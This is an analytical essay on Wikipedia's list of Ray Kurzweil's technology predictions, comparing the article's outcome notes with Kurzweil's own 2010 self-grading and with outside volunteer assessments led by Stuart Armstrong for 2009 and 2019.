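# Wikipedia's list of Ray Kurzweil's predictions, its outcome notes, and how they compare with other gradings

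## What the Wikipedia article lists and what its outcome notes say

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and author. He developed early machines that read print aloud to blind people, founded companies in music synthesis and speech recognition, and joined Google in 2012. The public knows him better as a futurist. Since 1990 he has published many forecasts, with target dates, about computers, medicine and the merging of people with machines.

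Wikipedia has a separate article on those forecasts, "Predictions made by Ray Kurzweil". Its editors collect predictions from his books and interviews, sort most of them by target year and, in a few places, note whether a prediction came true. People use the article as evidence of how good a forecaster he is. For example, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis cited it when he wrote that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions had come true, a figure that comes from Kurzweil himself. In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu graded the list as it stood when Diamandis's piece appeared and got 7%.

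Wikipedia's article changes as people edit it, but a blog preserved one version by reposting the text in June 2018 as *Ray Kurzweil in 2006* (2018), a title apparently taken from a photo caption. Here, an entry is one bulleted prediction in the article, usually an editor's paraphrase of Kurzweil. An outcome note is a remark in the article on whether, or how far, a prediction came true.

### Three books and one law

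Most of the entries come from three books. Kurzweil wrote one of them, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, between 1986 and 1989 and published it in 1990. It includes essays by other people in artificial intelligence, and most of its forecasts have loose dates such as "early 21st century".

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) matters most for the article because it has a chapter each for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The 2009 chapter covers hardware, education, disability, communication, business, politics, the arts, warfare, health and philosophy, topic by topic. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) reviews the chapter's topics in the same order, starting with "The Computer Itself". The chapters also contain dialogues with Molly, an invented young woman who is living in the year under discussion and adds details of her own. Anyone counting the book's predictions has to decide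 whether to include Molly's lines.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives many dates but no year-by-year timeline. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer with the raw capacity of a human brain by 2010, the same capacity for $1,000 by around 2020, and a computer that could pass the Turing test (conversing so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person) by 2029. He forecast that the Singularity, his name for a profound and disruptive change in what humans can do, would come in 2045.

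The books share a thesis that Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that the price-performance and capacity of information technologies grow exponentially along predictable curves. On this account, each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. As it levels off, people look harder for a replacement, which then follows its own S-curve. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, integrated circuits replaced separate transistors, and Kurzweil expected something else, perhaps carbon nanotubes, to replace integrated circuits around 2020. Together, the successive S-curves form an exponential curve. He also argues that better technology speeds up the development of still better technology, so the growth rate itself rises.

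Some entries follow almost mechanically from the law. *Ray Kurzweil in 2006* lists a $1,000 computer performing a trillion calculations per second for 2009. For 2019 it lists a $4,000 device performing 20 quadrillion per second, Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, and for 2029 a $1,000 computer with the power of a thousand brains. Computing power per $1,000 would therefore grow by a factor of 5,000 in the first decade and 4,000 in the second, doubling about every ten months. These predictions are specific enough to check against a price list.

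But most of the article's entries predict things that can't be calculated from a price curve, such as the share of text that people will dictate instead of typing, or whether governments will ban unassisted driving on highways. To get from cheap computing to those predictions, Kurzweil must also assume, without support from the law itself, that once the hardware is good enough, people will build the product, buy it and change their habits, all by the stated year.

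Luu thinks so many of the predictions failed mainly because they relied on accelerating growth, and also complains that Kurzweil rounds up to fit the curve. The clearest example is lifespan. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that humanity was adding "almost a half a year every year" to its longevity and would add more than a year every year within ten years. Luu puts the actual rate at about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with only 0.1 in the longer-lived groups. Most of the worldwide gain came from reducing the causes of unusually early death, so it is weak evidence of how much longer the longest lives will become.

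Luu has a similar complaint about computing. Kurzweil fitted his curve to points from the silicon era plus one much older, pre-silicon point, which Luu says bends the whole curve upward and makes ordinary exponential growth look faster than it is. According to Luu, chip engineers at the time already expected gains in processor speed to slow, and undergraduates learned this in class. The lifespan example is stronger because anyone can look up the life tables, while the chip example depends on Luu's reading of a graph and partly on Luu's memory of the period.

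### How the article is laid out

In June 2018 the article opened with a prose section, "Accuracy of predictions", which covered the three books in turn and then a few other sources. It was followed by a short passage on Kurzweil's response to critics and long lists of predictions arranged by book and year. The rest of the article consisted of predictions from interviews and a brief criticism section. The criticism included science journalist John Rennie's complaint, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, that most of the predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

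The lists appeared under the heading "Future predictions". The first item was a voice-activated typewriter that Kurzweil and his company were going to create by 1995.

A count of the entries in *Ray Kurzweil in 2006*, for the two older books and the years up to 2029, comes out like this:

| List, June 2018 | Entries | Entries with an outcome note |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 book, all dates | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 book, for 2009 | 39 | 1 |
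| 1999 book, for 2019 | 49 | 0 |
| 1999 book, for 2029 | 16 | 0 |

That makes one note for 119 entries. It was reasonable to leave the predictions for 2019 and 2029 without notes in June 2018, since neither year had arrived. But 2009 had ended more than eight years earlier, and the list still included "Most text will be created using speech recognition technology" without comment, though hardly anyone who worked in an office in 2009 would have recognised that description.

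Only six of the 119 entries in these lists have a footnote, and all six are in the 2009 list. For the others, a reader who wants to know what Kurzweil wrote has to find the passage in the book.

The entries are also hard to count. One entry for 2019 contains at least four claims: computers do most of the driving, unassisted driving is banned on highways, an onboard system takes the wheel from reckless drivers, and there are very few accidents as a result. Two other entries make the same claim, one that most business transactions involve a simulated person and a later one that the vast majority of business interactions involve a simulated retailer. An entry can also be too vague to settle. After "The basic needs of the underclass are met", an editor has added that Kurzweil did not specify whether this applied to all countries or only to the developed world. The editor's point is fair, but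 it isn't about whether the prediction came true, so it doesn't count as an outcome note.

In September 2009, someone asked on Wikipedia's talk page for *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil's 1999 book, why the article left out his predictions for 2009: "He made a lot of wrong predictions, I think that's remarkable." A second editor partly agreed. By 2018, the separate article on Kurzweil's predictions had a long list of those for 2009, but none of the wrong ones were marked as wrong.

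### The predictions the editors did check

The article assesses predictions only in its prose part, and only on a handful of subjects. The most successful of these predictions is about chess. In 1990 Kurzweil extrapolated from the improving performance of chess programs and concluded that a computer would beat the best human players "by the year 2000". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The prediction had a deadline and a clear result, and Kurzweil based it on a trend he had measured.

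*Ray Kurzweil in 2006* treats a second chess prediction more loosely. In October 2002 Kurzweil wrote that programs like Deep Fritz, running on ordinary personal computers, would "routinely defeat all humans" by the end of the decade. The editors cite two main results in support. One is Deep Fritz's 4–2 win in 2006 over Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, which is good evidence but falls a little short of showing that programs "routinely" beat "all" humans. The other is a win by Chessmaster 9000, a shop-bought game, over the US champion Larry Christiansen in September 2002, a month before Kurzweil made the prediction.

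Kurzweil was plainly right about the direction of the internet's growth. It had about 2.6 million users when his 1990 book came out, and he expected both the number of users and the amount of material online to explode. It is harder to say how accurate he was, because the editors don't give any figure he forecast to compare with the actual growth. They write that he "correctly foresaw" wireless as the preferred way of getting online, give the date as "the early 21st century", and cite no source. In 2018, the only direct quotation in the passage had a tag asking for a citation.

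The strangest success on the list is the prediction of the Soviet Union's collapse. The editors credit the 1990 book with forecasting that the country would fall because mobile phones and fax machines would break the state's control over information, though they also say it was already crumbling when the book appeared. As evidence, they cite former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who told Kurzweil in 2005 that decentralised electronic communication "was a big factor" in fostering democracy there. His remark concerns the cause of the change, so it may well support Kurzweil's theory about fax machines, but it is weak evidence that Kurzweil saw the collapse coming.

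The best outcome note in the article concerns a reading machine. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 blind people would have cheap, pocket-sized devices for turning printed text into speech, and here the editors test the adjectives separately, with prices:

- In 2005 Kurzweil introduced the K-NFB Reader, named partly after the National Federation of the Blind, at $3,495. It was portable, but neither cheap nor pocket-sized.
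- By 2008 the software ran on a Nokia phone and cost $1,595.
- An iPhone version came out in 2014 for $99, and an Android version in 2015 for $75.

On the date Kurzweil gave, the device fitted in a pocket but was still expensive, and the cheap version arrived about five years late. Readers who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether to call the prediction half right, late or nearly right. Kurzweil also went on to make the product himself, which gave him more influence over the result than a forecaster usually has.

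The note on protein folding is careful, but part of it addresses a different problem from the one in the prediction. Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers with enough capacity to simulate protein folding would arrive in 2005. The editors cite a 2010 simulation in which a supercomputer followed one very small protein, atom by atom, over a millisecond, and closely matched the experimental data. That looks like a hit five years late, though a machine may have the capacity for a task before anyone uses it that way. The editors then add that results from CASP, a biennial contest in predicting protein structure, show that current methods are still impractical for most unknown proteins. Predicting a protein's final shape is a different problem from simulating how it folds, so these results count neither for nor against Kurzweil. The remark also went out of date quickly, when DeepMind's AlphaFold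 2 predicted the structures of most of the contest's targets in late 2020 about as accurately as laboratory methods could determine them.

### The notes inside the lists

In the June 2018 version of the article, the list of predictions for 2009 has one outcome note, on the entry "People often play music alongside digital musicians". In brackets, the editors report that Kurzweil cited Guitar Hero and Apple's Magic GarageBand Jam as examples in his 2010 review. Guitar Hero is a video game in which the player presses buttons on a plastic guitar in time with recorded songs. The only thing in dispute is whether a recording of a band counts as a digital musician, and the editors rely on Kurzweil's own judgment of that, though they name him as the source.

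A later version of the article, from after December 2020, has a handful of notes in its 2009 list but still has none in its 2019 list, although every prediction there had come due by then. Its note on economic growth, like the one on digital musicians, repeats Kurzweil's own defence of the prediction. A reader who took these two notes as independent confirmation would be counting Kurzweil's opinion twice, once from his own review and again from Wikipedia.

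Other notes in the later version cite outside facts that don't settle whether the predictions came true. For a prediction about the price of 10 terabytes of computer memory, the editors cite the price of a disk. Disk storage is far slower than a computer's working memory and costs far less per byte, so the disk's price confirms the prediction only if Kurzweil meant storage of any sort, which the editors would need to show.

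The editors count Sequoia, a machine that IBM was due to have running in 2012, as the supercomputer that Kurzweil expected in 2010. An outcome note should state the two-year gap so that readers can decide whether to overlook it. Kurzweil himself labels predictions "essentially correct" if he expects them to come true within a few years of their date.

The cancer note is the weakest of them. In the 2018 wording, the prediction was that death rates for cancer and heart disease would continue to fall because of better medical technology. Checking that requires mortality figures and an argument that technology caused the fall, rather than, say, a decline in smoking. The note cites only a page showing that stem cell transplants exist, which doesn't show that death rates fell or that technology was the cause.

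### Eighty-nine or ninety

The article also reports Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions, but the count differs between versions. He counts 89 of 108 predictions as entirely correct by the end of 2009 in *Ray Kurzweil in 2006*, and 90 in the version from after December 2020.

Kurzweil's count of 89 entirely correct predictions is right, and Wikipedia's 90 is wrong. The 2018 text lists 89 predictions as entirely correct, 13 as essentially correct, 3 as partially correct, 2 as about ten years off and 1 as simply wrong, for a total of 108. Changing 89 to 90 would make the total 109. The text also gives 102 as the sum of the first two groups, which again requires 89. The error raises the share of entirely correct predictions from 82.4% to 83.3%, which shouldn't change anyone's opinion of Kurzweil, but anyone quoting the figure would do better to take it from him than from Wikipedia.

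## How Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009

Kurzweil graded the 2009 predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* twice within a year and got two different scores. IEEE Spectrum reports that in January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov posted seven of them that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions, that 102 were correct or nearly so, and that a full analysis would follow. That analysis, which counts 147 predictions, is dated October 2010 but cites events from as late as December. Over more than a hundred pages, Kurzweil quotes each prediction, labels it and argues for the label.

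| Kurzweil's label | January 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| Wrong, or about ten years off | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |
| Entirely or essentially correct | 102 (94%) | 127 (86%) |

Kurzweil doesn't explain where the other 39 predictions came from. The book was the same, so he presumably divided the text differently. For example, one sentence about encryption became two predictions. He graded the first, that virtually all communication is digital and encrypted, "partially correct". He graded the second, that government authorities have the keys, "correct", although his evidence includes India's 2010 demand that BlackBerry's maker hand over its keys, which suggests that India didn't have them. Dividing a passage into statements and grading each one separately ("splitting") can turn one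 doubtful prediction into a correct one and a partially correct one.

Splitting the predictions didn't improve his overall score, though. His score fell by eight points between January and October, almost entirely because the number of predictions he graded "partially correct" grew from 3 to 17.

A bigger problem is that the 147 items aren't the same size, and some repeat each other. One item on intelligent assistants includes a poll of users, a growing profession of "personality designers", and the two most popular assistants: Maggie, a waitress, and Michelle, a stripper from New Orleans. By contrast, Kurzweil marks himself right three times for predicting that virtual reality would still lack a convincing sense of touch, in games, virtual sex and entertainment. All three grades are correct, but they depend on the same fact. Dictation comes up repeatedly too. He grades the prediction that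 people would create most text by speaking "partially correct" in the chapter on computers and "wrong" in the chapter on education. The first version also includes the claim that the software is very accurate, which may be why he graded it higher, but he agrees in both places that the main claim is false.

### Three rules for reading a prediction

Kurzweil defends his labels with three rules. He says he made his predictions for decades rather than single years, so a short delay doesn't matter. He also says that "common" doesn't mean "most", and he counts any device with a processor as a computer, even if it isn't sold as one.

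The rule about decades affects his score the least, though it gets most of the attention. It supports the 12 "essentially correct" labels. Without those, he still has 115 of 147, or 78%, so whether the 86% is sound depends mainly on the items he calls simply correct.

Many of those predictions were correct without a generous reading. Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. In 2009, one graphics card that cost about $500 had a peak speed of 0.9 trillion calculations per second, another at the same price had a peak of 2 trillion, and the rest of the computer cost about $500 more. He was also right that China would become a powerful economic player, that distance learning would become commonplace, and that people would download music and books to portable devices.

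Other grades depend heavily on the grading rules. Kurzweil marks as correct, for instance, his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. He has some real examples, including a running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole. But much of his evidence consists of phones and music players carried in pockets, which aren't embedded in clothing, and one exhibit is a travel jacket with 18 pockets for them. He also cites a market researcher's figure of about 500 million processors for wearable products in 2009. In a later chapter he adds that about 25 million of them, or 5%, were embedded in clothing.

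Kurzweil also grades his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard as "correct", because music players, cameras, phones and game machines outnumber laptops. He says the original passage makes clear that he meant devices that make phone calls, go online, monitor the body and give directions. That's a fair reason to look beyond laptops, but not to count cameras and music players, most of which did none of those things in 2009. He also writes that every portable computer had a keyboard when he made the prediction. This is roughly true of laptops, but if phones count as computers in 2009, they also counted in the 1990s, and the prediction had largely come true before he published it.

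Kurzweil stretches the definition furthest for the prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He imagines someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player and a headset in their pockets and a notebook computer and a printer in front of them. Each device may contain more than one computer, he says, so the total is already close to a dozen. He also counts each core of a processor (a separate calculating unit on the chip) as a computer, which will soon take the total past twelve. On this basis he calls the prediction essentially correct. A reader in 1999 would surely have taken it to mean a dozen separate devices, without counting the cores inside each one.

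His prediction that the average household would have more than a hundred computers is closer to being correct. He cites an estimate of about 30 per home and 30 or more per car, which brings a family with two cars close to a hundred. He also calls this prediction essentially correct.

### Late predictions and evidence from 2010

Kurzweil's argument that a late prediction can still be "essentially correct" is most persuasive for supercomputers. He had predicted a machine capable of 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion calculations per second, by 2009. One critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong", and in late 2010 the fastest machine in the world was about an eighth as fast. But IBM was already building Sequoia, a 20-petaflop computer that started work in 2012. Because supercomputer speeds multiply so quickly, a large shortfall may amount to a delay of only three years, which makes "essentially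 correct" a reasonable description.

Kurzweil gives the next prediction on his list a better label than the previous one, although the result was worse. He predicted that people would link idle computers over the internet into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain, and he marks this correct. His main example, Folding@home, ran at 3.9 petaflops, less than a fifth of the 20 he assumes for a brain.

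Kurzweil's prediction that people would commonly use translating telephones for many pairs of languages is harder to grade. By his own account, no such product was on sale as of June 2009. Jibbigo, an iPhone app that translated speech between Spanish and English, came out that October, and versions for Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic followed in 2010. He rates the prediction "essentially correct" and points out that he wrote "commonly used", which is weaker than "ubiquitous". But an app a few months old isn't in common use, and a handful of languages doesn't make many pairs. Under disabilities, he cites the same app and gives a plain "correct" to his prediction that hearing people would commonly use translating machines.

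Much of his evidence comes from 2010, the year after the deadline. He marks as correct his prediction that phone calls in 2009 would routinely include high-resolution moving images, but in the same discussion he writes that most US wireless carriers don't yet offer video calling. His best example is Apple's FaceTime, from June 2010. He cites Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for games that went on sale in 2010, as evidence for several predictions about music and virtual reality. For machines that help paraplegic people walk, he cites a powered exoskeleton unveiled in October 2010, along with a Japanese robot suit and the iBot, a stair-climbing wheelchair.

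He could have handled all of these the way he handled online media. He says that most purchases of books, music, videos and games still involved a physical object in 2009 but that this largely changed in 2010, so he calls the prediction "essentially correct". Relabelling the video calls the same way wouldn't lower his headline score, because the 86% includes both labels.

Another year or two wouldn't obviously have made the military predictions more accurate. Kurzweil predicted that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller, and he calls this essentially correct. But the deployed aircraft he describes in most detail, the Raven-B, has a wingspan of four and a half feet and carries cameras, and the bird-sized ones were research projects. He also marks as correct his prediction that unmanned intelligent aircraft would dominate warfare, citing a rise in the number of American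 military drones from 167 to more than 5,000. Yet he writes that drones will "soon" outnumber manned aircraft, and his examples are mostly machines that people steer by remote control.

### The predictions he gave up

Kurzweil marks three predictions wrong. One is that most text would be created by speaking, which he thinks might come true within another ten years. Another is that drivers on long trips would use intelligent roads, where the car would lock on to sensors in the highway and the driver could sit back. He puts this about ten years off and cites the progress of driverless cars, although those cars didn't need special roads.

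The last prediction was that a company "west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon Line" would be worth a trillion dollars. Kurzweil meant Microsoft, which was worth about a quarter of that in 2010, and says he was partly joking. He notes that PetroChina briefly passed a trillion dollars in 2007 and jokes that Beijing, where it is based, is in a sense west of the Mississippi, but he doesn't count the prediction as correct. These look like the same three failures as in January, when he called one of them "tongue in cheek anyway".

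"Partially correct" covers a wider range. Kurzweil applies the label carefully to his prediction that synthetic voices would sound fully human, saying that the best ones do for a few sentences but not for a long passage. He is more generous to his prediction that music generated from the listener's brainwaves would be a popular genre. He calls it partially correct even though a company on whose board he had sat tested the technology on several hundred people, never brought it to market and became inactive. He is also generous to his prediction that deaf people would commonly use portable machines that turn speech into text, and that these would have eliminated the main communication handicap of deafness. The speech recognition existed, but by his own account nobody had yet aimed it at that market. Since he doesn't count partial successes in the 86%, this generosity does little to mislead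 readers unless they judge his record by the "only 2% wrong" figure.

Kurzweil also repeatedly cites his own companies' products, especially in the chapters on education and disability. Sometimes nobody else was making anything comparable, and a device he sold still shows that the technology existed. But his prediction about reading machines for the blind included the word "inexpensive", and he marks it correct, saying that his company's reader does exactly this, without mentioning that the software cost $1,595 in 2008.

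### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil uses a bet to explain why late predictions should count. In 2002 he and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, put up $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would, and the money, with interest, goes to a foundation of the winner's choice. In a film Kurzweil was making at the time, an artificial character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil admits that Kapor would then win the bet. But as Kurzweil understands it, Kapor thinks the forecast is wrong by centuries, if a computer ever passes at all. Kurzweil therefore argues that a pass in 2033 would still show that his picture of the future was the better one.

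This argument is a good one for the Turing test, where people disagree about whether machines can pass it at all. It's much weaker for most of the 2009 predictions. Hardly anyone in 1999 thought that a tablet computer weighing less than a pound was impossible or centuries away, so the date was most of what that prediction claimed.

It also fits badly with Kurzweil's own account of why he makes forecasts. He says that inventions usually fail because their timing is wrong, and that he studied technology trends to time his projects. Rennie takes up this point in IEEE Spectrum, arguing that anyone who had gone to market in the years after the book with a product that relied on self-driving cars or widespread speech translation could have been in trouble.

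The rules of the bet, published by the Long Now Foundation, set a much stricter test than a casual chat with a computer. Three judges each interview the machine and three people by text, for two hours per interview. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it's human. It also has to do at least as well as two of the three people when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

Machines have already passed shorter tests. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. That is far better than most people expected in 2002 and makes Kapor's side of the bet look weak, but it doesn't settle the bet, which calls for two hours with a determined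 judge rather than five minutes with a volunteer. As of December 2026, Kurzweil has three years left before he would have to rely on the argument about 2033.

### Which of his replies succeed

Rennie wrote his article before the long analysis was available, and wondered how Kurzweil had scored some of the predictions. Kurzweil had marked intelligent highways as wrong, falling cancer rates and continuous economic growth as correct, and the stock market as partially correct.

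The label for growth relies on the phrase "despite occasional corrections", and Kurzweil's figures do show the US economy growing in every year of the decade until 2009. The label for cancer has weaker support. He had predicted that bioengineered treatments would reduce the toll, but he gives little evidence that they did. He shows that the US cancer death rate fell from 200.7 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 178.2 in 2007, but he credits much of the fall to better imaging and says that the effects of the new genetic medicines will appear only in later statistics.

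Some of Kurzweil's replies to his critics are right. For example, he had predicted that eyeglasses with built-in displays would be in use, projecting images onto the retina. Critics called this false because hardly anyone owned a pair. He replied that he never said most people would own them, and that the US Army had used such displays for years. The critics had graded a bolder prediction than the one he made.

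Kurzweil's reply about three-dimensional chips fails. He had predicted that they would be in common use by 2009, and in January 2010 he told Anissimov that "many if not most" semiconductors were already three-dimensional. Rennie answered in IEEE Spectrum that they were a niche product, and cited a forecast that even in 2015 they would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest. In the later analysis, Kurzweil still labels the prediction "correct" but makes the much smaller claim that most chips *for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices* are three-dimensional.

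Rennie's complaint about loopholes is strongest where he compares replies like these. Kurzweil accuses critics of reading his words too narrowly, yet he often defends himself by reading them very narrowly. He insists on his exact wording for the eyeglasses prediction but lets "embedded" mean "in a pocket" for the clothing one. Either reading would be defensible if he applied it consistently, but a grader who can choose between them for each prediction will rarely have to record a failure.

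The book's invented dialogues give Kurzweil another way to avoid being held to a prediction. In the main text he predicts only that certain new drugs will help to reduce cancer. He then has a character from the future tell him that this was an understatement, because the drugs have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he replies that he wasn't willing to predict that. If the drugs had done so, admirers could have quoted the character's claim as a correct prediction.

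Rennie also objects that the successful predictions weren't very original. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals of the state-backed Minitel network to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers, and about 750,000 Americans subscribed to online services. Kurzweil's admirers praise him for foreseeing in 1990 that ordinary people would use networked computers every day. That prediction was accurate, but the earlier networks affect how much credit he deserves for it. A simple percentage doesn't reflect such differences, so among his 147 items, the forecast that the United States would still be the dominant military power counts as much as the one about the trillion-calculation computer.

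Kurzweil sent IEEE Spectrum an objection. According to the magazine's editor's note, his objection emphasised the word "foolproof", which an editor had mistakenly added to the article after Rennie had checked it. The magazine apologised. Kurzweil was entitled to complain about the word, but the correction does not change Rennie's examples.

Kurzweil's most general reply to critics is that they pick out the predictions he got wrong. He describes one commentator who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest. He made much the same point in 2012, after Alex Knapp argued in Forbes that the predictions for 2009 were mostly inaccurate. In a response published by Forbes, Kurzweil compared his full list of 147 predictions with Knapp's much shorter one.

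Kurzweil is right about the arithmetic. Even if all seven of Anissimov's examples had failed, 93% of the 108 predictions could still have been correct. Nobody can calculate a success rate from a few predictions chosen because they look wrong. But Kurzweil's objection to the selection doesn't change whether each of those seven predictions was right. He avoided selection by grading every prediction, but he was still grading his own work. A fairer test needed graders who hadn't made the predictions or chosen which ones to grade.

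## How volunteer assessors graded the predictions for 2009 and 2019

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organised two gradings by outsiders. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reported ratings of the 2009 predictions, and in 2020 he repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used Kurzweil's 1999 book as one of five case studies.

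Armstrong first graded the predictions alone. He counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the book's 2009 chapter, drew ten at random, and judged five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. A reader who graded the same ten before looking at Armstrong's answers counted only one or two as true. The reader attributed the difference mainly to Armstrong's rule of grading a paragraph "weakly true" if most of it held up, whereas the reader wanted every part to be basically right. Armstrong graded the paragraph about cables disappearing "weakly true", noting the rise of wireless equipment while admitting that his office was full of cables. The reader graded it "false" because he or she thought wired mice, displays and printers were still more common than wireless ones.

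### The 2009 predictions

For the full assessment, Armstrong divided the predictions into 172 statements, while Kurzweil's own analysis had 147. He asked for volunteers on Less Wrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and on Reddit's futurology board. Eighteen people signed up and nine submitted ratings, according to his companion post on the method, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they chose as 1 (true), 2 (weakly true), 3 (cannot decide), 4 (weakly false) or 5 (false).

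Assessors were told to give Kurzweil two extra years, until the end of 2011, because Armstrong suspected that Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. The instructions were otherwise stricter than Kurzweil's own rules. Assessors had to consider what a reader in 1999 would have understood by words like "routinely", and they could not give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. Someone who believed the prediction in 1999 also had to have been able to profit from it. But assessors were not to penalize obvious predictions, so "Computers will get faster" would have counted as true.

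Malo Bourgon ran a parallel assessment on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for their work. The results of both assessments are below, with the 2019 results for comparison.

| Assessment | Statements | Ratings | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, nine direct volunteers | 172 | 531 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia | 171 | 204 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
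| 2019, 34 assessors | 105 | 3,078 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

These percentages are shares of all the assessors' ratings pooled together, so assessors who rated more statements count for more. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, rated all 172 statements and supplied nearly a third of the direct volunteers' ratings. Armstrong checked whether this affected the result by averaging across the nine people instead, and the result hardly changed.

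It's less clear why the Youtopia volunteers were so much harsher. They could pick which statements to rate, and most statements got only one rating, so a few strict people could have changed the total a lot. Their instructions also left out a rule telling assessors to grade each statement separately from its neighbours, so they might have marked down a true statement because it was next to a false one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

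Both groups' figures were far below Kurzweil's own 86%. Armstrong called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The ratings support the criticism of his self-assessment well, but calling him an acceptable prognosticator requires a comparison. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was much better than chance. When readers asked what the chance rate was, he said this was a subjective impression, because the predictions were too varied and ambiguous to give a base rate. He also had no other forecaster from 1999, graded by the same rules, to compare Kurzweil with.

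### One hit in two, or one miss

The score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be "predominantly conventional". One assessor, who had marked the first claim false and the second true, wondered in a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* why they counted as two predictions.

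If graders split the passage into two predictions, Kurzweil gets one hit out of two, or 50%. If they grade it whole and read it strictly, he gets one miss and no hits. Graders can therefore report different scores even when they agree on every fact about American roads.

Other readers argued about which was fair. One said that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, so each deserves its own grade. Another replied that the second sentence only clarifies the first, since saying that intelligent roads are mainly for long trips already implies that local roads are ordinary. The second reader has the better argument, because local roads would have stayed conventional even if nobody had ever thought of an intelligent road, so getting that part right isn't evidence of Kurzweil's foresight. Armstrong's instructions don't settle the question, because it's hard to see how anyone could have profited from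 the prediction, yet assessors weren't allowed to mark it down for being trivial.

Splitting can also lower a score. If Kurzweil describes one invention in four sentences and it never arrives, he may get four misses where a grader of whole passages would record one. Armstrong's instructions gave the example of someone who predicts an attack on a certain date and then the number of people it will kill. If no attack happens, both statements are false.

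### The 2019 predictions

For 2019, Armstrong used 105 statements, and 34 assessors returned 3,078 ratings. About half of the ratings were plainly "false" and about 12% plainly "true". Assessors had no grace period this time, so the fall from 42% to 24% looks a little worse than it should. Armstrong also told them to ignore the pandemic, which had just moved many meetings and classes online, as Kurzweil had predicted for 2019.

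The statement with the best mean score, 1.3, was that the human underclass "continues as an issue". The next best, at 1.4, was that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, while databases stored practically every move they made. Armstrong defends both, arguing that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes and that the privacy prediction was far from trivial. The privacy prediction deserves more credit because it describes a particular conflict between two technologies, whereas a persisting underclass would have been a safe prediction in almost any year.

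All the assessors who rated the following five statements gave them a 5:

- Phone calls routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images, projected through displays worn on the eyes.
- People can be fooled about whether someone is physically present or is only a projection.
- A fully convincing artificial sense of touch, covering the whole body, is widely available.
- These technologies are popular for medical examinations and for sex.
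- People often prefer this way of interacting even when a human partner is nearby.

The first two predictions depend on very good three-dimensional projection and the other three on artificial touch. Kurzweil therefore gets five of his worst marks for two technologies that didn't arrive. Splitting predictions this way is harmful because it counts each missing technology more than once.

Assessors agreed much less about some other statements. Armstrong measured disagreement by the standard deviation of each statement's ratings, which would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the ratings were spread evenly over the five answers, and 2 if half the assessors said "true" and half said "false". The average was 0.97, which indicates moderate agreement. The highest was 1.7, for the statement that computation is everywhere, so lacking a computer is rarely an issue for students. Two people could easily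 agree on how many students had laptops but rate this statement differently because they interpreted "everywhere" and "rarely" differently.

Assessors chose "cannot decide" most often for the statement that people now "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. A reader objected that this wasn't a prediction, since anatomists had known about different brain regions for centuries. In the book, the sentence introduces claims about copying the brain's methods in machines. It was graded separately because Armstrong had extracted everything phrased as a statement about the future.

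### What the 12% measures

Twelve percent of the assessors' ratings were "true", but Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* incorrectly reported that the assessors had categorised just 12% of the predictions as true.

Dan Luu criticises Armstrong's assessments mainly on this point. Suppose ten people rate ten statements. If they all agree that one statement is true and the other nine are false, 10% of the pooled votes are "true". The figure is also 10% if each statement gets one "true" vote and nine "false" votes, so it doesn't show whether most people thought any of the statements were true.

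Luu looked at each statement's mean score in the 2019 data. Only three of the 105 round to "true", with means of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.45, and the fourth best is 1.6. By that measure, about 3% of the statements were true, a quarter of the figure people usually quote.

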